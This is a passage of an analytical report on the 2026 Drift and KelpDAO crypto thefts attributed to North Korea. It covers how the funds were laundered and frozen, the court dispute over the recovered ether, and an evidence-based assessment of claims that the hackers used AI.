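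Investigators have recovered very little. The August freeze and the $3.36 million that Circle froze earlier total about $12.6 million, or 4% of what the thieves took, and CoinTurk is the only source for the August freeze. Since nobody can freeze ether in a private wallet, police presumably froze the August funds at an exchange or after the thieves had swapped them for a stablecoin. On October 1, Drift began compensating its users with tokens for a share of a recovery fund, which CoinTurk says covered only about 1% of their losses.

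### How the KelpDAO thieves turned rsETH into ether

The KelpDAO thieves pledged the stolen rsETH on Aave as collateral to borrow assets that were easier to sell, according to DL News' *Aave secures emergency hearing to void ‘catastrophic’ restraining order*. They held 116,500 rsETH and could not easily have sold that much of a little-traded token before people learned that the bridge's reserve was gone.

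Aave is a program that lends without checking who borrowers are or whether they intend to repay. It relies on holding collateral worth more than the loan, which it sells if the collateral's price falls too far. That protection failed here because the theft had left rsETH without full backing. The thieves did not intend to repay, so they in effect sold the rsETH to Aave's depositors at a discount. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move USD71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* puts the resulting bad debt at up to $230 million. Much of the loss had therefore passed from KelpDAO to Aave, which is why Aave later fought for the frozen ether.

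Arbitrum's Security Council has emergency powers to change the network's core programs, so it could seize the 30,766 ether that the thieves left on Arbitrum. On Ethereum, only someone with the key to an address can move its coins.

The council did the same after the Binance theft in October. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-generated article with a human editor, reports that the council temporarily changed a contract on Ethereum that passes instructions to Arbitrum. The altered contract accepted transfers out of the thief's address without the thief's signature. The council took 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens, together worth roughly $31 million. The article does not say whether the council used the same technique in April.

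TRM says the April freeze "awoke the hackers" and set off a scramble to launder the rest. But the freeze saved about a quarter of the stolen value, and leaving the thieves undisturbed would probably not have saved more, because no council has the power to freeze ether on Ethereum itself.

As they rushed to move the money, the thieves used a tool called Umbra to hide some of the links between their wallets. Umbra lets someone send a payment to a new address that only the recipient can identify and spend from. Investigators can still see the sender and the amount because Umbra, unlike a mixer, doesn't pool different people's money, but they can't tell from the blockchain who received the payment. The thieves then exchanged about $175 million in ether for bitcoin, mostly through THORChain.

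### How a THORChain swap works

THORChain's operators run the same software on many separate computers and jointly control a vault on each blockchain. No single operator has a complete key to any vault.

A customer can exchange ether for bitcoin without opening an account by sending the ether to the vault on Ethereum with a note giving a Bitcoin address. Once enough operators have seen the payment, the software works out its value, in effect selling the ether for RUNE, THORChain's own token, and then selling the RUNE for bitcoin. The operators jointly sign a payment from the Bitcoin vault to the address in the note.

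Each of the two sales goes through a pool that holds RUNE and one other coin. If a pool holds X of the coin coming in and Y of the coin going out, someone who adds an amount x receives:

payout = x × X × Y ÷ (x + X)²

The price therefore gets worse as x grows relative to the pool. In an invented example, someone who sells 1,000 ether at once into a pool holding 10,000 would lose about 17% compared with the starting price, while someone who sells 100 would lose about 2%. Anyone exchanging a large sum has a reason to divide it up and give other traders time to refill the pool. The Binance thieves also moved their ether in small portions. CoinGape's *Binance Hacker Launders $136.8M in ETH via THORChain* (2026) reports that they exchanged 74,880 ether over about three hours on November 17.

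THORChain offers thieves little secrecy because it records every swap publicly, and the note on the incoming payment shows where the bitcoin went. CoinGape points out that thieves can still slow tracing by moving quickly between blockchains, which breaks up the trail. THORChain appeals to them more because it can handle very large sums and nobody blocks the transfers. TRM says most of the money from the Bybit theft passed through it in the week from February 24 to March 2, 2025.

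### Could THORChain refuse stolen money?

According to TRM, THORChain's developers and operators say their network is decentralized and has nobody in charge who could reject a transaction or switch it off. No operator could do either alone. If one refused to sign a payment to a thief, the others could still sign it.

The operators could still refuse as a group. The network's behavior depends on the software that most of them run, so they could agree to install a version that rejects listed addresses or stops trading in ether for a time. This would be difficult, because many people would have to cooperate, perhaps within hours, and imperfect, because thieves could switch to new addresses.

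TRM also says that recent posts on X by members of the project suggest the network can reject transactions, or could in the past. It doesn't quote the posts or say who wrote them, so this evidence is hard to assess. Elsewhere in the report, TRM says that no operator was willing to freeze the money, which implies that operators could have done so.

The operators may have honest reasons for not blocking addresses. They would have to rely on labels from companies such as TRM, and a wrong label would trap an innocent person's money. A network that blocked North Korean hackers could also come under pressure to block other people. But the operators earn fees from swaps, including swaps of stolen money, so they also have a financial reason not to block them. THORChain was still processing stolen money in November, seven months after the KelpDAO theft, when the Binance thieves used it to make swaps.

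### How brokers turn bitcoin into cash

The Chinese intermediaries who took over the KelpDAO laundering matter because North Korea cannot spend most of its bitcoin directly. It needs dollars or yuan, or someone to pay its suppliers in those currencies.

A broker provides these by finding someone who wants the opposite trade. For example, a business owner in China may want to get money out of the country despite its limits on buying foreign currency. The owner transfers yuan to a bank account the broker controls in China and receives bitcoin abroad. The broker can then use the yuan to pay a supplier or front company for North Korea. No bank sends money from the hackers to the supplier, and the owner may not know where the bitcoin came from. Wu Huihui allegedly did similar work for North Korean hackers in 2021, when front companies made the payments in dollars.

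The money then leaves the blockchain. RUSI, a British defense research institute, says in *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) that it can pass through organized crime, human intermediaries and cash, so investigators also have to follow it through banks and criminal networks. A "mule" carries cash for criminals or lets them move money through the mule's own bank account. The account's records may identify a launderer when a blockchain cannot, but police usually need help from the country where the bank is to get them.

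That help may be hard to get in China. In his November interview, reported by HeadTopics, TRM investigator Nick Carlsen said China actively obstructs investigations into North Korea's sanctions breaches. He said North Korean hackers carry out the theft and subcontract the laundering to Chinese criminal networks, which convert the money to cash, usually for a fee of 3% to 5% at each stage.

The total cost depends on the number of stages, and three would take between 9% and 14% of the money. Carlsen said that North Korea would still make an enormous profit if it gave up 30%, but at his rates that would take about seven stages at 5% per stage or twelve at 3%. The 30% therefore looks more like an extreme case than an estimate of the usual cost. Of the whole $175 million, the KelpDAO hackers would keep about $122 million if they paid 30%, or between $150 million and $160 million if they used three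 stages. Carlsen was speaking about North Korean thefts in general and gave no fee for this one.

It is unclear how much of the KelpDAO bitcoin the brokers have sold since April.

### Do the KelpDAO sums add up?

The frozen ether and the ether exchanged for bitcoin account for about 85% of the $292 million.

| Part of the KelpDAO money | Value | Share of $292 million |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen on Arbitrum | $71–75 million | 24–26% |
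| Exchanged for bitcoin by April 30 | About $175 million | 60% |
| Unaccounted for | $42–46 million | 14–16% |

Sources give different values for the frozen part because the price of ether changed, but they agree that it was 30,766 ether.

Much of the missing $42 million to $46 million may never have reached the thieves. The stolen rsETH was worth $292 million before the theft, but lenders advance less than the value of the collateral. Aave's bad debt roughly indicates how much the thieves borrowed there. If it was $230 million, they received less from Aave than the $246 million to $250 million that is accounted for. They probably raised the difference by borrowing elsewhere or selling some rsETH, unless the figures are too rough to compare.

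TRM described the $175 million as only a portion of the ether that had escaped the freeze, so the thieves still held some of it on April 30. Other organizations had also frozen some of the stolen money, according to DL News, which did not say how much. The thieves' remaining holdings were therefore probably between a few million dollars and $46 million.

### The fight over the frozen ether

Arbitrum's members planned to give the frozen ether to a fund for people who lost money because of the theft, until North Korea's creditors served their notice on May 1.

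The creditors had won three court judgments but never collected the money. In 2015, a US court awarded $330 million to Han Kim and Yong Seok Kim, relatives of a Christian minister whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000 and presumably killed. Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds* lists the other two judgments as $169 million over weapons sales to Hezbollah and $378 million over support for Japanese terrorist groups. The three total $877 million before interest, a figure Unchained also gives, and the frozen ether would have covered about 8% of it.

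Aave LLC, a company that develops Aave's software, asked the court on May 4 to cancel the notice. yyctrader reports in *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets* that the company wanted the creditors to post a bond of at least $300 million if the court kept the notice in place. The bond would be about four times the value of the ether, but the company argued that the freeze was endangering the whole lending service and its users. It also warned that nobody would stop a thief again if doing so led to a lawsuit.

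Aave's main argument, that a thief does not own what he steals, applies more simply to the rsETH than to the ether. The thieves stole the rsETH, but they borrowed the ether from Aave by pledging tokens that were not theirs. American law often distinguishes theft from fraud. A thief gets no title, while someone who obtains property by fraud may hold title until the victim cancels the deal. The creditors could use that distinction to argue that the ether belonged to the thieves for a time. The creditors would still have to show that the thieves were working for North Korea and that their claims rank ahead of those of the people who were defrauded.

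Arbitrum's members voted to release the ether, with nearly 91% in favor, according to an article on the website of the exchange MEXC. On May 8, Judge Margaret Garnett changed the notice to let them send the ether to Aave LLC. Aave agreed that the notice would bind it too, so the creditors keep their claim wherever the ether is held. The order did not decide who owns the ether.

The judge asked both sides for further written arguments on May 13 and postponed the next hearing, according to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026). It is unclear whether the court has since ruled on who owns the ether or whether any of it has reached Aave's users.

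Those users do not depend entirely on the outcome. The Block reported that by early May, crypto companies had raised more than $300 million to cover the losses from the theft. The companies were also counting on the frozen ether, so a win for the creditors would leave the companies about $71 million short. It is unclear whether anyone has frozen more of the KelpDAO money since April.

### Has anyone reported AI in the laundering?

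TRM has suggested that AI helped with the thefts, but neither its April nor its August report describes AI being used to launder the money. The August report says that how thieves launder stolen funds has changed far less than how they break in. They still use the same bridges, swap services and exchange accounts.

TRM Labs has also seen no use of AI in the on-chain laundering of ransom payments. It thinks this is probably because mixers, bridges and instant swaps already automate the work, so AI has little to add. The same reasoning applies to the April thefts. An ordinary program can divide ether into lots of 100 or send a hundred transfers in six hours, so the speed of the Drift thieves' first day is not a sign of AI.

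AI is more useful to launderers when they have to deal with an exchange. TRM has found criminals selling AI-generated identity documents for opening accounts and deepfakes for passing liveness checks, in which a customer proves on camera that they are a real person. Some buyers use the deepfakes to get frozen money released. Whoever controls the Bybit account that received 0.85 ether could have used such a service, but no published evidence suggests that they did. The KelpDAO thieves may have had less need for one, since they handed most of the work to brokers who already had ways to sell the bitcoin.

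## What has TRM Labs said about the attackers' use of AI?

TRM Labs suspects that North Korean hackers used AI in the two April thefts, but it has not reported finding direct evidence of AI in either theft. Its wording grew stronger from April to May, when its investigator Nick Carlsen said he highly suspected that AI had helped engineer both thefts. In August the company was more cautious and mainly described AI as a tool for deceiving people. Some headlines have nevertheless presented AI use as fact.

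### From speculation to strong suspicion

In 2025 TRM said that North Korea could use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to find security flaws, but it still described this as a future possibility. *Testimony of Ari Redbord*, written by TRM's head of policy for a US House committee, divides criminals' adoption of AI into three phases. It gives this use as an example of the earliest phase, "Horizon", in which a use is "possible but not yet operational".

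TRM Labs did not mention AI in its first report on the Drift theft, on April 2. It first did so in a single sentence of its April 30 report, where it wrote that its analysts had "begun to speculate" that North Korean hackers were using AI tools for reconnaissance and social engineering. It cited the increasing precision of attacks like the one on Drift, which had required weeks of manipulating "complex blockchain mechanisms", whereas North Korea had traditionally relied on simple thefts of private keys. TRM Labs named no other theft as an example and did not list the speculation among the report's key findings.

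The claim was much stronger by May 15. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* cited TRM in reporting that the attackers in both thefts "appear to have used artificial intelligence to select targets and design exploits". Carlsen told Bloomberg, "I highly suspect that North Koreans used AI to engineer both", and added, "This is all stuff North Korea never used to do."

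In 15 days, the suspicion had spread from Drift to KelpDAO and from studying targets to designing the attacks. The list of tasks no longer included social engineering. Part of this change may come from Bloomberg, because the list is the reporter's summary of TRM's view, and TRM does not appear to have published the stronger claim itself. Carlsen's own word, "engineer", could mean finding the weakness, planning the operation, writing the code or all of these.

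Carlsen inferred that the attackers used AI from how sophisticated the thefts were. He did not mention AI-written code, chatbot logs or any other direct trace. More than half a dozen security researchers told Bloomberg that judging whether hackers use AI "isn't an exact science". They look at the methods, the sophistication of the attack and how hard the target would have been to identify. Bloomberg found no evidence that the attackers had access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability.

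### What TRM wrote in August

TRM Labs returned to the subject on August 17 in its AI-in-Crime Adoption Index, which rates how far criminals who use cryptocurrency have adopted AI. TRM wrote that in the largest crypto thefts of 2026, AI "has not been shown to generate the exploit code". It saw more signs of AI use in human infiltration (getting into a company by deceiving or planting people), where AI was "potentially lowering the cost and increasing the success rate".

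This is compatible with Carlsen's statement in May that he suspected AI had helped to engineer the April thefts, since he could suspect this without proof. Hackers could also use AI to plan an exploit and then write the code themselves. But Carlsen had emphasized the novelty of the thefts, while TRM now attributed both to "social engineering rather than novel technical exploits" and did not repeat his suspicion about AI.

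TRM was less careful elsewhere in the same report, where it wrote that North Korea "has turned AI into operational tradecraft". Its examples were "AI-run social engineering" and the use of deepfakes by North Korean IT workers. According to TRM, these workers use AI to invent identities, improve stolen photographs and pass video interviews at companies they later rob. These claims are about North Korea's hackers in general. No published account of the Drift or KelpDAO theft describes a fake employee of this kind.

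TRM did not claim that AI had found the weaknesses at Drift and KelpDAO, though one passage could be read that way. In it, TRM explained how language models help attackers analyze the public code of blockchain programs and adapt known exploits, then called North Korea "the clearest example of this trend" and described the April thefts.

### How the Index is scored

TRM scores four types of crime: scams, hacking, ransomware, and narcotics and darknet markets. Each gets a rating from 0 to 100 on three measures:

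- Prevalence is the share of known activity that shows a connection with AI.
- Lifecycle breadth is the number of stages of the crime in which there is evidence of AI use. The five stages are targeting, deception, execution, laundering and cash-out.
- Sophistication is how advanced the use is, from simple generated text or images to deepfakes and autonomous systems.

TRM combines the three ratings into what it calls a weighted composite. If this is an ordinary weighted average, the calculation is:

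score = (a × prevalence) + (b × breadth) + (c × sophistication), where a + b + c = 1

TRM does not give the weights in its description of the method, and they can change a score considerably. For example, a type of crime that scores 30 for prevalence, 60 for breadth and 75 for sophistication would score 55 overall with equal weights. It would score about 49 if prevalence counted for half and the other two for a quarter each, and 60 if sophistication counted for half instead.

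TRM then uses the scores to place each crime in one of three stages. "Horizon" now means that AI use is nascent, "Emerging" that it is active and growing, and "Mature" that it is established on a large scale. The lowest stage had a different meaning in Redbord's testimony. TRM now puts narcotics there even though some drug sellers already advertise with AI-generated photographs. Scams are Mature, while hacking and ransomware are Emerging. The hacking category combines North Korean thefts with exploits by other attackers, so its rating does not measure North Korea's use of AI separately.

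The overall score for 2026 is 54, up from about 28 in 2024. TRM wrote that criminals' adoption of AI had grown 40% year on year, which is close to the average annual growth between those two scores. The score also rises when criminals use AI in more stages of a crime or in more advanced ways, so the 40% figure does not mean that 40% more criminals are using AI.

The ratings draw on TRM's own blockchain data and a review of other evidence, and TRM's specialists in each type of crime check them. Where TRM cannot measure AI use directly, it relies on "a considered expert assessment". It does not specify which ratings depend on this, but the hacking rating probably does, since blockchain data can show when a thief moved money but not whether a language model wrote the message that deceived an employee. For scams, TRM can count victims' reports, and it found that the share in which AI was part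 of the scam had grown about thirteenfold since 2022. For hacks, it gives the number of incidents and the losses but not the share that involved AI.

The hacking score is therefore poor evidence about whether AI was used in the April thefts. If the specialists who set the score already suspected that it was, the score would include that suspicion. And because the score describes hacking as a whole, it could be perfectly accurate even if neither theft involved AI.

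To compare years fairly, TRM counts a capability for a given year only if a dated source shows that it existed by then. This stops analysts from assuming that criminals had today's tools in 2024. But the score can also rise because researchers publish more about criminals' use of AI, even if the criminals' behavior has changed less. TRM also has a commercial interest here, because it sells Ardence, an AI investigation platform that it promotes as a way to disrupt "AI-Enabled Crime".

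### Carlsen's statements in November

Carlsen spoke about AI again after the Binance theft of October 29. A Bloomberg report that The Straits Times carried in November paraphrased him as saying that TraderTraitor's novel techniques suggested it was making "ample use of AI in its recent hacks". The report does not specify which hacks or tasks he meant. His statement could include the KelpDAO theft, which TRM blames on TraderTraitor, but it does not cover the Drift theft that first led TRM to speculate about AI, because TRM does not blame that one on TraderTraitor.

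Carlsen told the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun on November 4 that North Korean hackers' ability to search for targets with AI was approaching a supernatural level and that AI had made their social engineering more refined, according to HeadTopics' summary of the interview. If the summary is accurate, this was his firmest statement yet, because he treated the hackers' use of AI as established and described how well they use it. But the summary may have omitted any caution he expressed.

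The table sets out the statements in order. All of them date from 2026.

| Date | Speaker | Theft concerned | Task assigned to AI | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | TRM Labs | Drift | None | No mention of AI |
| April 30 | TRM Labs | Drift, as an example | Studying targets; deceiving people | "begun to speculate" |
| May 15 | TRM Labs, paraphrased by Bloomberg | Drift and KelpDAO | Choosing targets; designing the exploits | "appear to have used" |
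| May 15 | Carlsen, quoted by Bloomberg | Drift and KelpDAO | To "engineer" the thefts | "highly suspect" |
| August 17 | TRM Labs | The year's largest thefts | Human infiltration | "potentially"; writing exploit code "has not been shown" |
| November 2 | Carlsen, paraphrased in The Straits Times | TraderTraitor's "recent hacks" | Not specified | Techniques "suggest" ample use |
| November 4 | Carlsen, summarized by HeadTopics | North Korean hacking, in an interview about Binance | Choosing targets; deceiving people | Stated as fact |

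### Did TRM say that AI coordinated the thefts?

TRM Labs does not appear to have published any claim that AI coordinated either operation. In its first report on Drift, TRM wrote that the attackers had prepared their infrastructure, created the fake token and deceived Drift's staff in parallel "with careful coordination". But it did not attribute the coordination to AI, and people can organize several tasks at once without AI.

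The August Index doesn't fill the gap, because coordination is not one of its five stages. TRM Labs described a ransomware attack in which an AI agent carried out the technical work from reconnaissance to encryption without human direction, but it did not link that attack to North Korea.

Carlsen's remark that AI helped to "engineer" the April thefts comes closest to a claim that AI coordinated them, since "engineer" could include coordination. Bloomberg also reported that some experts suspected the hackers of using AI for "planning and design", but planning an operation is different from running it, and Bloomberg did not attribute that phrase to TRM.

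### How headlines turned the suspicion into fact

Bloomberg first published its May article under the headline *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). That headline is about hackers in general, but other publications soon made a more definite claim about the April thefts.

One example is The Next Web's *AI gave North Korean hackers a $600 million month* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting. The headline credits AI with the success of both thefts, which even Carlsen had not done. The article is more cautious, but it still made a stronger claim than Bloomberg had. It reported Carlsen as saying it was "highly likely" that the attackers had used AI to select targets and design exploits. Bloomberg had used "highly likely" for his view that they had some help from AI, and the weaker "appear to have used" for those two tasks.

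The same outlet did something similar after the Binance theft. Constantin (2026) wrote in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that the hackers "may be using AI" and that its use "has not been confirmed", although the headline stated it as fact. On the same day, EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) opened by reporting only that AI "may be helping" them.

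Both articles drew on the Bloomberg report in which Carlsen inferred "ample use of AI". The version of that report in The Straits Times had already gone further than Carlsen. Its opening paragraph presents AI as a "powerful new tool" that the hackers now have, and his more tentative view appears several paragraphs later.

Press reports also changed TRM's account of what the attackers used AI for. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026), an article on the August Index, includes North Korean hackers among those using AI to discover vulnerabilities. TRM had linked AI-assisted discovery to the rise in code exploits by attackers in general, and its summary of North Korea's methods listed only fake IT workers and social engineering. The Block also left out TRM's statement that nobody had shown that AI wrote the exploit code behind the year's largest thefts.

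## Does the published evidence show that AI was used in the April thefts?

No published evidence shows that the Drift or KelpDAO thieves used AI. The argument that they did rests on how sophisticated the thefts were and on a rise in other hacks, but neither would be surprising if the thieves had used no AI. They may still have used it, most plausibly for research and drafting messages. The lack of evidence doesn't rule this out, because using a chatbot that way leaves almost no trace on a victim's computers.

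### The argument from sophistication

The security researchers Bloomberg interviewed in May infer AI use from signs such as an attack's sophistication, which they said is not an exact science. The signs in the April thefts support a reasonable argument that the hackers used AI. North Korean hackers had traditionally stolen private keys, but in less than three weeks two of their groups robbed large services in more roundabout ways. The Drift attackers had to work out how to combine Solana's durable nonces, the Security Council's powers and the collateral rules. The KelpDAO attackers had to learn which data LayerZero's verifier would accept when its other sources failed.

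The teams may also be small. The Straits Times reported that TraderTraitor may have only about a dozen members, and according to HeadTopics, TRM investigator Nick Carlsen thinks only about 20 people do the core work in North Korea's cyber operations. AI can help a few people learn an unfamiliar system quickly. AI use would also explain why two groups improved at the same time, and why hacks of all kinds rose sharply in the same month.

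But these signs are strong evidence only if they would be unlikely without AI. AI mostly saves time, and the attackers had plenty of it. The Drift group spent about six months on its target, and Drift said the operation needed an organization's backing and significant resources. The KelpDAO group had six weeks between deceiving LayerZero's developer and taking the money. The Drift attackers worked fast once, when Drift's move to a new multisig cancelled their signatures and they replaced them within three days. By then they had prepared the rest of the attack and needed two people to sign again.

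North Korea's hackers also had experience with more than simple key theft before 2026, although Carlsen told Bloomberg that the April methods were new for North Korea. According to LayerZero, TraderTraitor robbed Bybit by attacking Safe, which supplied the exchange's wallet software. If TraderTraitor also robbed KelpDAO, it again reached its target through a supplier. The hackers who robbed Radiant Capital in 2024 used a false identity to deceive an employee and spent weeks preparing programs on four blockchains. TRM's own August report lists tricking an authorized signer and planting malware through a fake job offer among "a familiar set of methods".

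The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world’s best, experts say* offers the hackers' skill as an explanation and does not mention AI. Michael Barnhart of DTEX said that some of North Korea's most experienced hackers work in TraderTraitor. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said the group is expert at working out how a company's systems and staff approve transfers. The KelpDAO theft required similar expertise, but this is less relevant to the Drift theft, which TRM attributes to a different group.

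The hackers may also have practiced on smaller targets. Segye Ilbo's *"이직 제안인 줄 알았는데"…바이낸스 뚫은 北 해커의 가짜 면접*, a South Korean news report from November, describes Chainalysis's findings on fake job interviews that get victims to download malware. Chainalysis had confirmed dozens of thefts from individuals' wallets through such interviews. It put losses from North Korea-linked attacks of this type at more than $14.3 million over 18 months, and suggested that the hackers may have used small targets to refine their methods. The code that infected LayerZero's developer may have been a test for job candidates, so the attackers could have rehearsed that step many times.

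However, nobody has established that the earlier thefts did not involve AI. Chatbots were already in wide use when hackers robbed Radiant in October 2024, so the hackers may have gained some of their experience with AI's help. This also weakens Carlsen's comparison, because if the hackers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025, only better tools, or better use of them, could explain a change in 2026.

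TRM's examples, Drift and KelpDAO, were the two largest thefts in the first half of 2026. Large services are usually harder to rob than small ones, so the biggest thefts in any year will tend to look elaborate whether or not the thieves used AI.

If AI had greatly reduced the work these operations require, North Korea might have carried out more of them. In its April report, TRM Labs wrote that the pace had not changed and that North Korea's best teams still ran only a few precisely targeted operations a year. The unchanged pace is weak evidence against a large effect, because winning people's trust may limit the pace more than research or programming does.

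The sophistication of the thefts makes AI use slightly more likely. A step that skilled people could not have completed in the time available would be much stronger evidence, but nobody has identified one.

### Were the weaknesses hard to find?

The researchers told Bloomberg that they also consider how hard the target would have been to identify. By that test, the case that the attackers used AI is weak, because much of what they needed to know was public.

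Solana offers durable nonces to all its users, and anyone could look up on the blockchain how many signatures Drift's multisig required and whether it had a timelock. The administrator's powers were also public. According to Rekt, a website that covers crypto thefts, the security company Neodyme reviewed these powers, which included opening markets and changing their settings, in a 2024 audit of Drift. Someone who looked at the audit after the theft told Rekt that it had not rated this arrangement as a flaw of any severity. A careful reader could still have learned from the audit how valuable control of the administrator's account would be.

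KelpDAO's reliance on a single verifier was just as visible. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits blockchain programs, pointed out that LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two. Runtime Verification, another auditing company, explained that KelpDAO's auditors would not have caught the problem because their job was to check the code, and the weakness was in a setting. But the setting was on the blockchain, so a short program could have listed every application that relied on one verifier. An attacker could have got the idea of looking for such applications from a chatbot or from LayerZero's documentation.

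LayerZero's internal systems were harder to understand because outsiders could not see them. The attackers had to know which nodes the verifier used, when it switched between them and how the monitoring tools checked them. They spent more than two weeks inside the company's cloud systems and could also read its code. A language model would have been useful, since it can quickly explain a large amount of unfamiliar code. Experienced engineers could also have learned this in two weeks, so the time the attackers took does not indicate whether they used AI.

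### Does the rise in hacks point to AI?

The researchers called the sudden rise in hacks a clear indicator that hackers were using AI. Bloomberg reported that DeFi exploits almost doubled from March to a record number in April, and The Next Web put April's total at 28 to 30. Aneirin Flynn, who runs the security auditing company Failsafe, said AI had cut the time needed to find a weakness in a blockchain service from months to days or even hours.

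AI is a plausible cause of much of this rise, because language models can help attackers search public code for known mistakes. But hackers might also have copied each other or found more poorly protected services to attack. TRM Labs described the increase in its own monthly counts as steady across the first half of the year, so April looks less like a sudden break.

The rise in incidents is much weaker evidence of AI use in the Drift and KelpDAO thefts. According to TRM, the additional incidents were overwhelmingly exploits of flaws in code, which accounted for a small share of the money stolen. About 4% of the half-year's hacks (roughly eight) caused 75% of the losses. Neither April theft exploited a flaw in a smart contract. The Hacker News quoted TRM's judgement that Drift's critical weakness was "not a smart contract bug" but deceived signers and the missing timelock. At KelpDAO, the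 contract released the money because it received a genuine signature, which the attackers obtained by tampering with servers.

An example with invented numbers shows how little the rise should change the estimate for either theft. Suppose that before seeing it, someone thinks there is a 70% chance that AI is now a great help to hackers. Suppose also that the Drift thieves would have used AI to design their attack with a probability of 40% if it is a great help and 20% if it is not. The overall probability that they used it is:

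(0.70 × 0.40) + (0.30 × 0.20) = 34%

If the rise in hacks then persuades this person that the chance of AI being a great help is 95%, the result is:

(0.95 × 0.40) + (0.05 × 0.20) = 39%

So a large change of mind about hackers in general raises the estimate for Drift by only five percentage points. Other inputs would give other results, but the rise contains no information about what these thieves did. It can affect the estimate only indirectly, by showing what the tools can do.

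### How much weight does TRM's opinion deserve?

According to HeadTopics, Carlsen worked on North Korean money laundering at the FBI from 2009 to 2021, and he has continued to follow the subject at TRM. His opinion that the April methods were new for North Korea therefore counts for more than an outsider's. But he could be right that the hackers changed their behavior without knowing why, and his published background in following money gives him no special view of what software they used to plan a theft.

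TRM could also have evidence that it has not published. In a November television interview reported by 홍 in *김수키보다 위험한 조직…한국 거래소도 표적*, Carlsen said TRM had further proof that TraderTraitor robbed Binance but did not want to teach the hackers how to avoid detection. TRM could withhold evidence of AI use for the same reason, though Carlsen was talking about who robbed Binance, not about AI. But in August, TRM wrote that nobody had shown that AI generated the exploit code behind the year's largest thefts, or discovered by itself the new kinds of attack behind the industry's largest thefts. It would be odd for TRM to write this while holding proof to the contrary.

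TRM has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI tools for investigators, such as Ardence, which become easier to sell as police forces and exchanges worry more about criminals using AI. Its August report pairs four ways AI helps criminals with four ways it helps those who pursue them, and describes TRM's own products as "AI-native investigations software". Flynn and some of the other experts in Bloomberg's article also work for companies that sell protection against hackers.

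This is a reason to look for evidence beyond TRM's opinion, but not to dismiss that opinion. TRM's cautious statement in August is more credible than its earlier suspicion because the caution went against its interest.

### What the victims' reports contain

LayerZero's 17-page May report includes the work of Mandiant and CrowdStrike. It describes the malicious software and the tampering with the servers in detail but does not mention AI or language models.

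The report also lists the outside services that the two malicious programs on the developer's laptop contacted. None is a known AI provider, so there is no sign that these programs used a commercial language model while they ran. Investigators did not recover the program that selected which data to falsify or the tool that probably inserted the other programs into the running servers. Either could in theory have contacted a model, but neither had an obvious need to, because the verifier had to receive one particular false record, which the attackers could prepare in advance.

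Drift's April account does not claim that the attackers used AI either. The closest it comes is its mention of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Drift named Cursor and another editor, VSCode, because a known flaw in them may have let the attackers run hidden software on a contributor's computer. Exploiting a flaw in the contributor's editor would not show that the attackers had used AI. Drift's June update, which reported Mandiant's conclusion, does not mention AI.

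How much the lack of published evidence means depends on the kind of AI use. If the KelpDAO attackers had asked a chatbot to explain LayerZero's documentation or polish a message, the conversation would be on their own computers or the provider's, and the victim would see only the finished message. Even malware written with a chatbot's help would be hard to recognize. Analysts can look for signs of AI in a programmer's comments, but comments are removed when the code is compiled, and LayerZero's investigators mostly had compiled programs to examine.

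Some invented probabilities illustrate the difference. Suppose a report like LayerZero's would mention AI 5% of the time if the attackers had used it only for research and drafting, 70% of the time if their malware had contacted a language model, and never if they had not used AI. The lack of any mention of AI in LayerZero's report would then lower the probability of research and drafting from 50% to about 49%, but the probability of malware that contacted a model from 50% to about 23%.

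LayerZero would probably have mentioned clear signs of AI use if its investigators had found them. It was in a public dispute with KelpDAO over who was to blame, and the attackers' use of AI would have made its own failure easier to excuse. Drift's silence is weaker evidence. Its April account was preliminary and left out details to protect the investigation, and its June update summarized the forensic evidence in a single sentence. The attackers had also deleted their Telegram chats, where signs of AI-written messages would most likely have been.

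Other victims have reported AI use. VOA's *북한, AI로 직원 속여 ‘가상화폐 탈취’…‘코드 아닌 사람 노려’* describes an April 15 report in which Zerion, a cryptocurrency wallet company, blamed North Korea-linked hackers for a theft of roughly $100,000. Zerion believed the hackers had used AI to refine their messages and had shown its staff AI-edited images and video. So victims can sometimes spot AI, particularly when attackers use it to fake someone's appearance. But TRM noted in its discussion of scams that many victims never realize criminals used AI against them.

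### Which tasks might AI have helped with?

In May, Bloomberg reported TRM's view that the attackers appeared to have used AI to select their targets. But attackers looking for large sums would hardly have needed AI to notice Drift or KelpDAO. Drift was the largest exchange of its kind on Solana, and Runtime Verification described KelpDAO as one of the largest services in its part of the market. The attackers had chosen Drift by the fall of 2025, so any AI that helped them choose it must have been available by then.

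Microsoft has since studied how North Korean groups use AI. According to SBS's *핵미사일보다 치명적인 한 방…AI 달고 8조 원 털어간 북한 해커들* (2026), Microsoft placed Jade Sleet, its name for TraderTraitor, among the three groups that had integrated AI most fully, but found that people still set the targets. AI may well have helped the April attackers gather background information on their victims, but no published evidence shows that it did, or that it chose them.

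Of the possible uses of AI in the thefts, TRM has most consistently suggested deceiving people. A language model could have written much of the material for the false traders' "fully constructed identities", as Drift called them. It could also have helped them prepare for technical conversations or answer messages in fluent English. But Drift did not say that AI had produced any of the profiles, and people have long invented such identities without it.

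The most persuasive parts of the deception were the in-person meetings, where deepfakes would have been of little use, and the deposit of more than $1 million. Even less is known about LayerZero, because its report does not describe the messages that persuaded the developer to copy the code. Carlsen said of TraderTraitor in November, "Their bread and butter is the human part." Help with writing is the most plausible use of AI in both thefts, but it is unconfirmed.

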